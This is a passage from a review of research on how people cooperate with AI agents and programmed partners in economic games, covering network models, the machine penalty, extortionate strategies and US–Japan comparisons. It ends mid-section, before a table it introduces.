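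A fixed rule can sometimes have the same effect without any prediction. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a receiver either accepts or leaves both with nothing. There were 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, and offers were either 50% or 10%. AI receivers that rejected every low offer led both groups of people to behave fairly. One AI receiver was enough when imitation was weak (K = 0.1), but about 58 were needed when it was very strong (K = 100). AI proposers that always offered half had no effect under very strong imitation. The strict receivers' rule makes a stingy proposer earn less than a fair one, which a fixed cooperation rate cannot do. This is possible because the receiver sees the offer before acting.

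### How many agents a network needs

If agents cost money to run, a developer also wants to know the smallest number needed to favor cooperation. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) answers this for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbors, k. In the model, people copy only other people, and payoffs influence them only slightly. Cooperation counts as favored if people cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

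Without agents, this happens in the donation game when b/c is above k, because neighboring cooperators help each other. When b/c is lower, a large enough share of agents can make up the difference. Fu and colleagues consider two kinds. Tit-for-tat-like agents give a neighbor the payoff of mutual cooperation if the neighbor cooperates and of mutual defection if not. Neutral agents give everyone a payoff of zero, rather like an empty place in the network. The smallest shares that make cooperation favored are:

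- tit-for-tat-like agents: ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)
- neutral agents: ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1))

With four neighbors and c/b = 0.286, the first formula gives 0.143/3, or about 5%, and the second gives 0.143/0.857, or about 17%.

Adding agents increases cooperation up to a point, then reduces it. Neutral agents separate cooperators from defectors who would exploit them, but too many also keep cooperators from forming clusters and leave defectors with no cooperating neighbor to copy. In simulations of 800-node networks, Fu and colleagues found that cooperation peaked when agents made up 40% to 50% of the network, and that the peak came at a lower share for tit-for-tat-like agents than for neutral ones.

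A fixed-rate agent fits into the same equation, and what follows is a derivation from that equation, not one of the paper's own results. A person who cooperates with the agent earns qb − c on average, and one who defects earns qb. The difference is −c, and q has dropped out. In the equation, the agents' share of the network is multiplied by:

2 × (payoff from cooperating with an agent − payoff from defecting on it) + T + P − R − S

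For the donation game, T + P − R − S equals 2c, so the whole expression is −2c + 2c = 0. Cooperation is then favored only if b/c is above k, the same condition as without agents. Fixed-rate agents therefore cannot make cooperation favored through payoffs, regardless of how many there are or how often they cooperate.

With the settings of those simulations, the formulas give these approximate results, compared with 42% human cooperation without agents:

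| Agents | Smallest share that favors cooperation | Best share | Human cooperation at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat-like | 5% | 41% | 78% |
| Neutral | 17% | 48% | 56% |
| Fixed rate, any q | none | none | always below 50% |

A neutral agent, which has no effect on anyone, does more for cooperation than one that always cooperates. A cooperator loses c to every fixed-rate neighbor and gets nothing from it that a defector wouldn't also get, whereas cooperators and defectors do equally well with a neutral neighbor. Fixed-rate agents can still weaken the pull towards defection, because they leave people with fewer human neighbors to copy. A 41% share of these agents would raise cooperation to about 46%.

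With other payoffs, the rate does matter. The expression becomes:

(2q − 1) × [(P − S) − (T − R)]

The bracket is fear minus greed. Where fear is stronger, as in the stag hunt, agents help cooperation if they cooperate more than half the time. They must cooperate less than half the time to help where greed is stronger, as in the snowdrift game and the 5/3/1/0 prisoner's dilemma. Agents with q = 0.5 don't affect which move is favored in any of these games. In that prisoner's dilemma with four neighbors, however, cooperation would not be favored even if almost the whole network were defecting agents.

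This theory leaves out the influence agents have when people copy them. The results also depend on cooperators gaining from their place in a network, and the grid experiments with students found little sign that they do.

Instead of playing the game, agents could influence who plays with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020) describes experiments in which bots intervened in how 1,024 people chose their partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, and the intervention worked better than adding bots that played tit-for-tat.

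### More cooperation but lower payoffs

So far, a developer who got more cooperation usually also got a higher total payoff. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows how cooperation can rise without a higher total payoff. Each bot adds a fixed amount to every neighbor's payoff, or subtracts it, regardless of what the neighbor does. The bots don't play the game themselves. A platform's software might do something similar by promoting or demoting posts.

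Such bots change nothing in a population where anyone can meet anyone, because they affect cooperators and defectors equally, but they do have an effect on a grid. He and colleagues simulated a grid of 10,000 places, each with eight neighbors, using a mild prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.05, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.05) with strong imitation. Without bots, 58% of players cooperated. Bots that gave each neighbor 1 point lowered cooperation, while bots that took 1 point away raised it, eventually to 100%. As clusters of cooperators formed, most bots ended up next to defectors, so defectors received most of the gifts and fines.

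Each bot also replaces a person from whom its neighbors could have earned points. With these payoffs, T + S equals R, so people's average earnings from each other are proportional to the share who cooperate. Without bots, 58% of people cooperate, and they earn an average of 58% of 8 points, or 4.6 points per person. If 10% of places hold bots that each take 1 point, and every person cooperates, a person earns 7.2 points from human neighbors and loses 0.8 to bots, which leaves 6.4. With 30% bots, the total is 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2. Beyond about 21% bots, people who all cooperate earn less than they did when there were no bots and only 58% of them cooperated.

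Fixed-rate agents that do play can produce the same split. In the snowdrift population where people copy only each other, people's average payoff changes once there are more than enough agents to make everyone cooperate or everyone defect:

| Agents in the snowdrift population | Human cooperation | People's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.86 |
| One per person, never cooperate | 100% | 0.75 |
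| Four per person, always cooperate | 0% | 0.96 |

With one never-cooperating agent per person, people do all the digging, half the time alone. With four always-cooperating agents per person, only the agents dig, and people are better off than in either of the other cases. A regulator who judged agents by how often people cooperate would choose the never-cooperating agents.

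## Experiments with programmed partners, fixed and responsive

Psychologists began pairing people with fixed-rate partners around 1960. The partner was usually a list of moves, but the experimenter introduced it as another participant in a separate room. Nearly all of these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma. People often defected, as expected from the payoffs, but few groups stopped cooperating altogether.

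### Early tests of the rate

Solomon (1960) had people play six rounds for imaginary money with a partner that always cooperated, never cooperated or cooperated only if they did. According to the literature review in O'Grady's thesis, people cooperated most with the conditional partner, and cooperation did not differ reliably between the other two. Solomon also asked people what they thought the partner was trying to do. When it always cooperated, half said it wanted both players to gain, but 36% said it didn't want to win or didn't understand the game, which nobody said about the conditional partner.

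Bixenstine, Potash and Wilson (1963) ran longer games with less extreme rates. For 30 rounds, 48 people played a partner that cooperated either 83% or 17% of the time, and the two groups cooperated about equally often. For the next 60 rounds, the partner matched the person's moves 83% of the time, and its earlier rate still made no clear difference to how often people cooperated.

Two later experiments gave similar results. In 80-round games that Komorita ran in 1965, men cooperated at the same low level whatever the partner's rate. Women cooperated more when the partner's rate was higher, but never in more than about 30% of rounds. Gahagan and Tedeschi (1968) had 72 people play 110 rounds with a partner that cooperated 50% or 75% of the time and sometimes promised to cooperate. The rate by itself had no effect.

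Extreme rates made more difference. *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (Keiffer and Deutsch, 1967) compared a partner that always cooperated with one that never did, over 30 rounds with payoffs of 20, 10, −10 and −20. In the last five rounds, people cooperated 60% of the time with the partner that always cooperated and 7% of the time with the one that never did. Only six people faced each partner in this version of the game.

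The standard deviation among individuals in that experiment was about 26 percentage points within each group. If people in the 1963 experiment varied as much, a comparison of 24 people with 24 others would miss a true difference of 15 points about half the time. The early null results therefore don't show that moderate rates have no effect.

Some experimenters changed the partner's rate partway through. Bixenstine and Wilson (1963) had 80 people play 200 rounds. For some, the partner started at 95% cooperation, dropped to 5% and then recovered. For the others, it started at 5%, rose to 95% and fell again. People cooperated more with the partner that started at 5%, perhaps because they saw it become more cooperative, which a partner with a fixed rate never does.

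### Two kinds of player behind one average

O'Grady reports that in an unpublished experiment by Chammah, about half of the people cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and the rest exploited it. An average can easily hide such a split. In Keiffer and Deutsch's figures, average cooperation with the partner that always cooperated stayed between 53% and 60% in every block of five rounds, but one person cooperated in only one round out of 30 and another in all 30.

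Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that a partner who always cooperates rewards whatever the person does first, and so gives them no reason to change. In the long run, tit-for-tat rewards only cooperation. The six people who faced it cooperated in 1, 19, 25, 27, 28 and 30 rounds, so all but one mostly cooperated.

The way the experimenters displayed the payoffs mattered even more. Some participants saw the usual table of joint results. Others saw what each of their own moves gave to themselves and to the other player, and had to add the effects of the two players' moves together. The total payoffs were identical in all four versions:

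| What participants saw | Average cooperation with a partner that always cooperated | Range across individuals, out of 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Table of joint results | 57% | 1 to 30 |
| Cooperate: 0 for me, 10 for other; defect: 10 for me, −20 for other | 19% | 0 to 11 |
| Cooperate: −10 for me, 20 for other; defect: 0 for me, −10 for other | 28% | 3 to 16 |
| Cooperate: 10 for me, 0 for other; defect: 20 for me, −30 for other | 87% | 17 to 30 |

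In the last version, a person who defects takes an extra 10 points and visibly fines the other player 30. Keiffer and Deutsch think people didn't want to look so greedy, but admit they have no data to support this. This was the only version in which people cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that played tit-for-tat, with whom they cooperated 45% of the time. With only six people per version, the exact percentages mean little, but their range is wide enough to suggest that people were not simply working out the payoffs.

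### O'Grady's 150-round experiment

In spring 1969, O'Grady recruited male students at Michigan State University for a much longer test. The payoffs in cents were T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, in the same proportions as Keiffer and Deutsch's. Each of the 120 students played 150 rounds, supposedly against another student. Half of them faced a fixed-rate partner, which cooperated 70% or 90% of the time. The other half faced a partner that copied their last move 70% or 90% of the time and otherwise did the opposite. In each of these four groups, half of the students also exchanged a note with the partner after round 23.

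O'Grady analyzed rounds 31 to 150, on the assumption that students would have formed an impression of the partner by then. The last two columns follow from the payoffs:

| Partner | Average human cooperation | Cents per round from always cooperating | Cents per round from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 70% | 49% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fixed at 90% | 40% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Copies 70% of the time | 50% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
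| Copies 90% of the time | 69% | 0.7 | −0.7 |

A student who always cooperated would have earned the same from the partner that cooperated at a fixed 90% rate as from the one that copied the student 90% of the time. The two partners differed only in how they treated defection, and students cooperated far more with the one that responded to it.

Among students who exchanged no notes, those with the 90% partner cooperated less (27% of rounds) than those with the 70% partner (44%), although the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). Random errors by students trying to maximize their payoffs don't explain the difference, because cooperating with a fixed partner cost exactly 1 cent a round at either rate. Dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't explain it either. With these payoffs, Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution of envy and guilt implies that 30% of people would cooperate with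 the 90% partner and nobody would with the 70% partner. The prediction is close to the observed rate for the 90% partner but far too low for the 70% partner.

Cooperation with the two fixed partners also diverged over time. In rounds 31 to 40, it was roughly 55% with both. With the 90% partner, it fell to 39% by rounds 71 to 80 and never rose above 40% in any later block of ten rounds. With the 70% partner, it was still 54% in rounds 71 to 80 and mostly stayed at 45% or more after that. So students were still changing how much they cooperated long after round 50, which suggests that a fifty-round game with a generous agent could overstate how much people will cooperate in the long run.

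Santa-Barbara describes 300-round games between pairs of people in which cooperation started near 50%, fell by about 10 points over the first 40 rounds, rose until about round 150 and then leveled off. By then, most pairs had settled into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. O'Grady's students could not settle into either with a fixed partner, because nothing they did made its next move more predictable. Their cooperation with the 90% partner didn't recover.

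Participants also did not converge on full defection. O'Grady's mathematical model assumed that people exploit a partner they see as a "martyr", one that cooperates however they treat it. The model predicted that cooperation with the fixed partners would drop almost immediately to near zero. O'Grady concluded that some people must cooperate even with a partner they see as a martyr, and proposed changing the model to allow for this.

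### What people believed about the partner

O'Grady's experiment used notes to test what happens when people learn that a partner is unresponsive. In its note, the fixed partner recommended mutual cooperation and said it would mostly cooperate "no matter what you do". The copying partner warned in its note that it would stop cooperating if the student stopped.

O'Grady expected the fixed partner's note to invite exploitation, but students who received it cooperated more. With the 90% partner, cooperation rose from 27% to 53%. In a further experiment, 60 men were told that they were playing a machine, and they were compared with 60 from the first experiment who thought they were playing another man. Every partner in this comparison either cooperated at a fixed rate of 90% or copied the player 90% of the time.

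| Partner | Told it was a man | Told it was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 90%, no note | 27% | 27% |
| Fixed at 90%, with note | 53% | 15% |
| Copies 90% of the time, no note | 64% | 50% |
| Copies 90% of the time, with note | 75% | 61% |

Across all conditions, men cooperated 55% of the time with a partner they thought was a man and 38% with a machine, an early example of the machine penalty. But when the fixed partner sent no note, men exploited it equally whether they thought it was a person or knew it was a machine.

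The same announcement had opposite effects depending on whether the men thought it came from a man or a machine. A promise to keep cooperating may look like generosity that deserves a return when a man makes it, but coming from a machine it is closer to a description of how the program works, and a player can conclude that defecting is safe. However, each cell of the table holds only 15 men, and those who thought they were playing a man also wrote a note of their own, whereas the instructions for the machine game mentioned only receiving one. Writing a note may itself have committed the men to cooperating, since in an experiment by Loomis that Santa-Barbara describes, people who received notes exploited their partner more often than people who sent them.

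Sermat (1967) found more evidence that people cooperate less when they think the partner's moves are already settled. A simulated partner defected for 50 rounds and then cooperated for 20. Some participants were told that it could change its strategy at any time, and others were told that it had committed to a strategy in advance. In the last 20 rounds, those who thought the partner was free to change cooperated significantly more. One would expect this if people sometimes cooperate because they fear losing the partner's goodwill, or because they are grateful for a choice it didn't have to make.

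Marlowe, Gergen and Doob (1966) used a partner that cooperated 80% of the time, the same rate as the agent in our example, over 30 rounds. In one of their experiments, people exploited the partner significantly more when they didn't expect to meet it afterwards. People playing with an AI agent don't expect to meet it, so experiments in which participants expect to meet their partner may overstate how well people treat the agent.

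A partner's kindness can also arouse suspicion. In Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), pairs of people each had to send a message through a shared channel that held only one message at a time. Whoever got through first could control the rest of the game. A simulated "pacifist" partner always let the participant go first and never retaliated. When the pacifist explained its intentions, some participants stopped dominating it, but others carried on and decided that it was trying to trick or embarrass them. The task was not a prisoner's dilemma, so the study has no cooperation rate to compare with the others.

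People can estimate a fixed rate fairly well. Halpin and Pilisuk, who used a fixed list of moves, also asked participants to predict each one. Of the last 100 moves on the list, 72 were cooperative. Participants who knew they faced a preset series or a computer predicted 71 cooperative moves, while those who thought they faced a person predicted 81. The gap was statistically significant over all 200 rounds but not over the last 100.

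Even the accurate group didn't use its knowledge well. Someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right in 72 of those rounds, but someone who scattered 71 predictions of cooperation at random would have been right in only about 59. People who match frequencies this way when predicting might also mix their moves in the game, although a constant choice would earn more.

### Men and women

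In a second side study, O'Grady compared 60 men with 60 women, all without notes and with partners that either cooperated at a fixed rate of 90% or copied the player 90% of the time. Men cooperated 37% of the time with the fixed partner and 65% with the copying one, while women cooperated 61% and 48% of the time. With the fixed partner, the gap between men and women widened as the game went on, and in the last ten rounds men cooperated 30% of the time and women 63%.

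O'Grady's combined averages were 49% for the fixed partner and about 57% for the copying one. On their own, these averages would suggest that responsiveness matters little, although it seemed decisive in the men-only experiment.

Hartman (1972), in *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, called this reversal a consistent finding and proposed that men try to maximize their own gain, while women try to be fair and to maximize the joint gain. His experiment supported the theory only in part. Women responded to how exploitative the partner was, but not to whether it reacted to their moves. Other studies in O'Grady's review found no difference between the sexes. All of these participants were young Americans studied fifty or more years ago, so the pattern may reflect what people expected of men and women there and then more than how either would treat an AI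 agent now.

### How much a partner must react

Pool and Grofman's computer copied the player's last move with probability p, which was either 5/8 or 7/8. They chose one value below and one above the point where cooperating starts to earn the player more than defecting. The payoffs in pfennigs were T = 8, R = 5, P = 0 and S = −3.

Cooperating instead of defecting costs the player 3 pfennigs in the current round, whatever the computer does: 8 − 5 if it cooperates, and 0 − (−3) if it defects. In return, the computer's chance of cooperating in the next round rises from 1 − p to p. Each time it cooperates instead of defecting, the player earns 8 pfennigs more, again whatever the player does. Cooperation therefore pays if:

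8(2p − 1) > 3, which means p > 11/16

The calculation is simple because R + P equals T + S, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount in every round. Pool and Grofman show that a player should either always cooperate or always defect when this holds.

| Chance that the computer copies | Pfennigs per round from always cooperating | Pfennigs per round from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
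| 5/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 7/8 | 4 | 1 |

The same reasoning applies to any partner that reacts only to the person's last move. In this game, the partner's probability of cooperating after the person cooperates must exceed its probability after they defect by more than 3/8. The difference is 1/4 for the 5/8 computer, 3/4 for the 7/8 computer and zero for every fixed-rate partner. O'Grady's payoffs also meet the condition, but with them the difference must exceed 1/3, which corresponds to copying the person's last move two thirds of the time. The partner that copied 70% of the time was only just above this threshold, which helps to explain why cooperation with it fell from 71% in rounds 31 to 40 to 44% at the end.

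Pool and Grofman's participants knew that they were playing a computer and received their winnings in cash. Leaving out the first and last rounds, they cooperated 30.3% of the time with the 5/8 computer and 48.5% with the 7/8 one. Of the 41 participants, 35 cooperated more with the 7/8 computer. When the computer changed between the first game and the second, people followed it in both directions:

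| Change from first game to second | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation in second game | People who moved in the profitable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 to 7/8 | 32% | 48% | 16 of 21 |
| 7/8 to 5/8 | 42% | 26% | 17 of 20 |

These people responded to incentives, but only partly. With the 7/8 computer they still defected in just over half of the rounds, although constant defection earned 3 pfennigs a round less than constant cooperation. The benefit of cooperating comes one round later, so a person who judges each move only by its immediate earnings will miss it.

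Some players also received a hint that the computer might be reacting to their moves. They cooperated more than players without the hint, at 37% compared with 25% with the 5/8 computer and 55% compared with 43% with the 7/8 computer. Pool and Grofman had expected the hint to help people find the better strategy, but with the 5/8 computer the extra cooperation lost them money. The hint was true in this experiment, but a person who wrongly suspects that a fixed-rate agent is reacting to them could also lose money by cooperating more.

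The experiment also filled a gap, because Pool and Grofman had found hardly anything about different degrees of copying in Oskamp's comprehensive 1971 review of programmed strategies. The few studies that had varied the degree compared a partner that always copied with one that copied half the time. The second is a fixed-rate partner with q = 0.5, because it is equally likely to cooperate after either move. People cooperated more with the partner that always copied, as the threshold predicts.

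### Extortionate and generous programs

Responsive programs can also divide the gains from cooperation unequally. Take a program for the 5/3/1/0 game with these chances of cooperating:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the program cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the program cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the person cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the person always cooperates, the program ends up cooperating 64% of the time, and the person earns 1.91 points a round while the program earns 3.73. If the person always defects, the program soon defects too, and both earn 1. However the person plays, the program's average gain above 1 point is three times the person's, which is why such programs are called extortionate. Generous programs instead take more than half of any shortfall from full cooperation.

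Someone who always cooperates would earn the same 1.91 points from an agent that cooperates at a fixed rate of 64% as from the extortionate agent, and might not be able to tell the two apart over fifty rounds. But defecting would raise their earnings to 3.55 with the fixed agent and cut them to 1 with the extortionate one. A person who cares only about points should therefore cooperate with the extortionate agent and defect against the fixed one.

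In the sixty-round experiment by Hilbe and colleagues described earlier, many people refused to give in and cooperated far less with the extortionate program than with the generous one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 64 people played 500 rounds knowing that they faced a computer. Once people had learned how the programs behaved, they cooperated about equally often with both kinds, so the extortionate one earned more. The experiments differed in both length and what people knew, so either could explain the different results.

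### Programmed players in groups

Keiffer and Deutsch also ran a three-person prisoner's dilemma, an early group experiment with secretly programmed players. People cooperated 53% of the time when the programmed players always cooperated and 32% when they never did. Having two partners instead of one made no significant difference.

In another version, teams of three people had to agree on each move. Teams cooperated 34% of the time with an opposing side that always cooperated, compared with 57% for individuals. The difference was not significant, but it suggests that people may exploit a partner more when they decide together. Teams cooperated 63% of the time with tit-for-tat, so they weren't reluctant to cooperate in general. Pylyshyn, Agnew and Illingworth (1966) found that pairs deciding together cooperated more than individuals did with a program that mostly played tit-for-tat, and increased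 their cooperation faster. Perhaps people in a team are quicker to spot what earns them the most, which would mean cooperating with a responsive partner and defecting on a fixed one.

In larger groups, it is harder to tell whom people are responding to. In Suri and Watts's web-based experiment, people contributed more when their direct neighbors included always-generous players. But a contribution to a shared pot also benefits other people, so some of the increase could come from generosity towards human neighbors.

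### Suspicion, small stakes and students

Most of these experimenters lied about who the partner was, and people with fixed partners were more likely to suspect it. After the game, O'Grady asked whether the experiment had involved deception. Of the 60 students with a fixed partner, 27 suspected it, compared with 15 of the 60 with a copying partner. In pilot work, Bixenstine, Potash and Wilson had also found that people stopped believing that an unvaryingly kind partner was human. This confounds comparisons of fixed and responsive partners, because the groups differed in suspicion as well as in how their partners played.

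It is unclear how much students' suspicions distort the results. With the fixed 70% partner, students who suspected deception cooperated in 60% of rounds, and those who didn't in 43%. With the fixed 90% partner, suspicious students cooperated less (33% against 48%), but that difference was not significant. O'Grady also points out that students' play could have influenced their suspicions, since how a person plays affects what they can notice about the partner.

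The stakes in O'Grady's experiment were low. Cooperating with a fixed partner cost a student a cent a round, or $1.50 over the whole game, and students expected to take home at most $2.50. It's hard to say what larger sums would do, because studies comparing real and imaginary money point in different directions. Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1969) found that people cooperated about 50% of the time for imaginary dollars and 31% for real ones. But Santa-Barbara reports that when Gallo and McClintock had pairs of people play a trucking game, only 2 of 16 pairs made a profit with imaginary money, while 14 of 16 did with real money.

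Instructions probably mattered as much as money. In a one-round game run by Deutsch, cooperation was 89% among people told to consider the other player's welfare, 36% among those told to do as well as they could for themselves, and 13% among those told to beat the other player. Most later experimenters, including Keiffer and Deutsch, told people to earn as much as they could, which may have made exploiting a fixed partner seem like the goal.

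Students may also cooperate more than other people do with a partner that usually cooperates. Knapp and Podell (1968) compared students, psychiatric patients and prison inmates. The simulated partner cooperated 50% of the time for 24 rounds, then switched to either 20% or 80%. The three groups cooperated at similar rates with the 20% partner, but students cooperated most with the 80% partner, followed by patients and then inmates.

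## Experiments that compare an AI partner with a human one

People may respond differently to the same cooperation rate when they know it comes from a machine. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the partner's behavior the same and vary only what people believe about the partner. In O'Grady's early comparison, men cooperated 17 percentage points less with a machine than with a human, averaged over all conditions. In recent experiments, this gap has ranged from zero to about 40 points.

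### Single-round games

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, with either another participant or an AI agent, and most of the games paid 2 cents a point. The researchers first measured how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then programmed the agent to cooperate with the same probability. They told participants that the agent was software "that makes its own choices" and that its developers wanted it to weigh outcomes as people do. They did not say how often it cooperated.

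They used the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can either end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player either shares, so that both get 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Trusting and sharing are the cooperative moves.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
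|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | – | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | – | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100, 70, 30, 0 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Snowdrift | 100, 70, 0, 20 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 50, 100, 50, 0 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People might cooperate less with machines than with other people because they expect machines to defect, or because they expect machines to cooperate and want to exploit that. The results favor the second explanation, since people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. In the snowdrift game, the figures were 73% and 57%.

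The penalty also appeared only in games where defecting earned more on average than cooperating. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 30 points more however often the partner cooperates. In the snowdrift game, defecting earns more if the partner cooperates over 40% of the time, and it earned 14.5 points more on average with an agent that cooperated 69% of the time. In the stag hunt, cooperating earned 36 points more than defecting with an agent that cooperated 86% of the time, and people cooperated almost as often with the AI as with each other. First players in the trust game, who also gained on average by cooperating, trusted the AI as readily as a person. People would behave this way if they felt less guilt towards machines.

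In the stag hunt, 91% of the people who expected the AI to cooperate cooperated too. This is also evidence against the idea that people simply want to beat the machine, because defecting on a cooperating AI would have put them 50 points ahead of it but earned them only 50 points instead of 100.

The evidence is strongest for second players in the trust game, who knew that their partner had already cooperated. Their 41-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for the 13-point differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. These are significant at the 5% level only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051.

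### Equal cooperation, different motives

People can exploit machines more than humans while cooperating with them nearly as often. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people in the United Kingdom play ten single rounds of a similar prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner labelled as a human or an AI. A computer actually picked every partner's move at random, so both kinds cooperated about half the time.

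People cooperated in 50.7% of rounds with supposed humans and 47.8% with supposed AIs, which was not a significant difference. Their motives for defecting did differ:

| Share of all choices | Partner labeled human | Partner labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 51% | 48% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 35% | 31% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 15% | 21% |

With AI partners, people defected slightly less often out of distrust and more often to exploit their partner than they did with human partners. These differences partly cancelled out, so a researcher who recorded only people's moves would have seen little sign that they treated AIs differently.

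The partners also had gender labels, which affected cooperation more than whether the partner was human. People cooperated 62% of the time with women, 55% with female AIs, 40% with male AIs and 39% with men. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the labels may have made the AIs seem more human, which could explain why they found a smaller penalty than the American experiments did. They say this needs testing. Each person also met both kinds of partner within minutes, so some may have tried to treat them consistently.

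### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

Exploiting a partner may feel less bad when the partner is a machine. To test this, Karpus and colleagues designed a new game in which the first player can end the game or continue. If they continue, the second player can take a sure payoff or let the first player choose between splitting $2 equally and keeping all of it. Letting the first player choose is a kindness, because it can't earn the second player more than the sure payoff and may leave them with nothing.

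At that last step, 43% of people shared with a person and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything reported significantly less guilt if their partner was an AI.

The trust game gives a rough estimate of how much less guilt people feel towards an AI than towards a person. A second player who shares gives up 30 points to avoid finishing 100 points ahead, which in Fehr and Schmidt's model is worthwhile for anyone with a guilt weight of at least 0.3. If guilt were the only motive, 75% of people would have a weight that high towards a person and 34% towards an AI. Cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma requires the same minimum weight, so about two thirds of people would defect on an AI even if it always cooperated.

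People in Japan may feel differently from Americans about AI partners. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan in 2021 (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*). They translated the instructions, kept the stakes similar and compared the results with those of 604 people from the American experiments.

| Cooperation rate | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the AI | US, with a person | US, with the AI |
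|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

After the game, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, the average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, while Japanese participants felt about as guilty towards an AI as towards a person.

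The comparison reuses the original American figures, so it doesn't check the earlier result with new American data. It also doesn't rule out that people in Japan cooperate slightly less with an AI than with a person. Among second players in the trust game and people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The contrast between the two countries was statistically clear in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

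It is also unclear whether guilt causes the difference. Only people who had exploited their partner could report how guilty they felt, and those who would have felt guiltiest may have cooperated instead. Karpus and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. They mention survey evidence that people in Japan are more willing to believe that robots have emotions, but they also suggest that people there may worry more about their reputation, or think more about a human who could gain or lose through the machine.

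### Repeated games

The evidence so far suggests that a cooperative machine does not overcome the penalty, even over many rounds in which people can see how it behaves.

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with S++, a bot that learns as it plays. S++ rewards cooperation, tolerates occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers correctly told roughly half of each group whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

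In round 1, people cooperated about equally with supposed humans and supposed bots. In rounds 2 and 3, they cooperated significantly less with a supposed bot, whatever it had done so far. The gap was about 10 points and lasted through the 50 rounds. The bot was better than people at keeping its partner cooperating, but it lost this advantage when people knew it was a bot. The researchers also told 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

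Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports a similar effect of disclosure when an AI makes decisions on a person's behalf. Partners cooperated less if they knew an AI was involved but behaved normally if they were unsure whether one was.

A program that learns can make the penalty larger. S++ starts with the payoff of mutual cooperation as its target and lowers that target when people defect, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. It lowered the target further when people knew it was a bot than when they didn't. Some of the 10-point difference may therefore come from people reacting to this change in the bot's behavior. A fixed-rate agent keeps cooperating at the same rate when people defect, so the same prejudice might produce a smaller penalty.

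With S++, people who cooperated more tended to earn more, so the prejudice against cooperating with known bots probably cost them money. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed-rate agent, the same prejudice would raise their earnings.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared single-round and repeated games in a laboratory experiment. Their artificial agent acted as a human would and on behalf of a human. In single-round prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In repeated games with a known end, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent than with a person. People who said they expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to exploit the agent than a human.

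### The chance of another round

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied repeated games without a known last round. They recruited 1,847 people online, and each played ten games, with a new partner each time. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. After every round, the game had a 40%, 55% or 85% chance of continuing, depending on the group.

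The researchers chose these values to lie on either side of a threshold at which theory predicts a jump in cooperation:

threshold = (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

The threshold here is a 70/120, or about 58%, chance of another round. At that chance, a person who thinks their partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect does equally well with either strategy. If the chance is higher, cooperation does better on average because there is more to gain from a lasting relationship. There is no such threshold with a fixed-rate partner.

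Each participant knew which of three kinds of partner they had:

- another participant
- an "imitator", a program that copied how people in the first group had reacted in similar situations
- an "optimizer", a program that had learned to earn as many points as it could against the imitator

The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game, leaving out the first three games.

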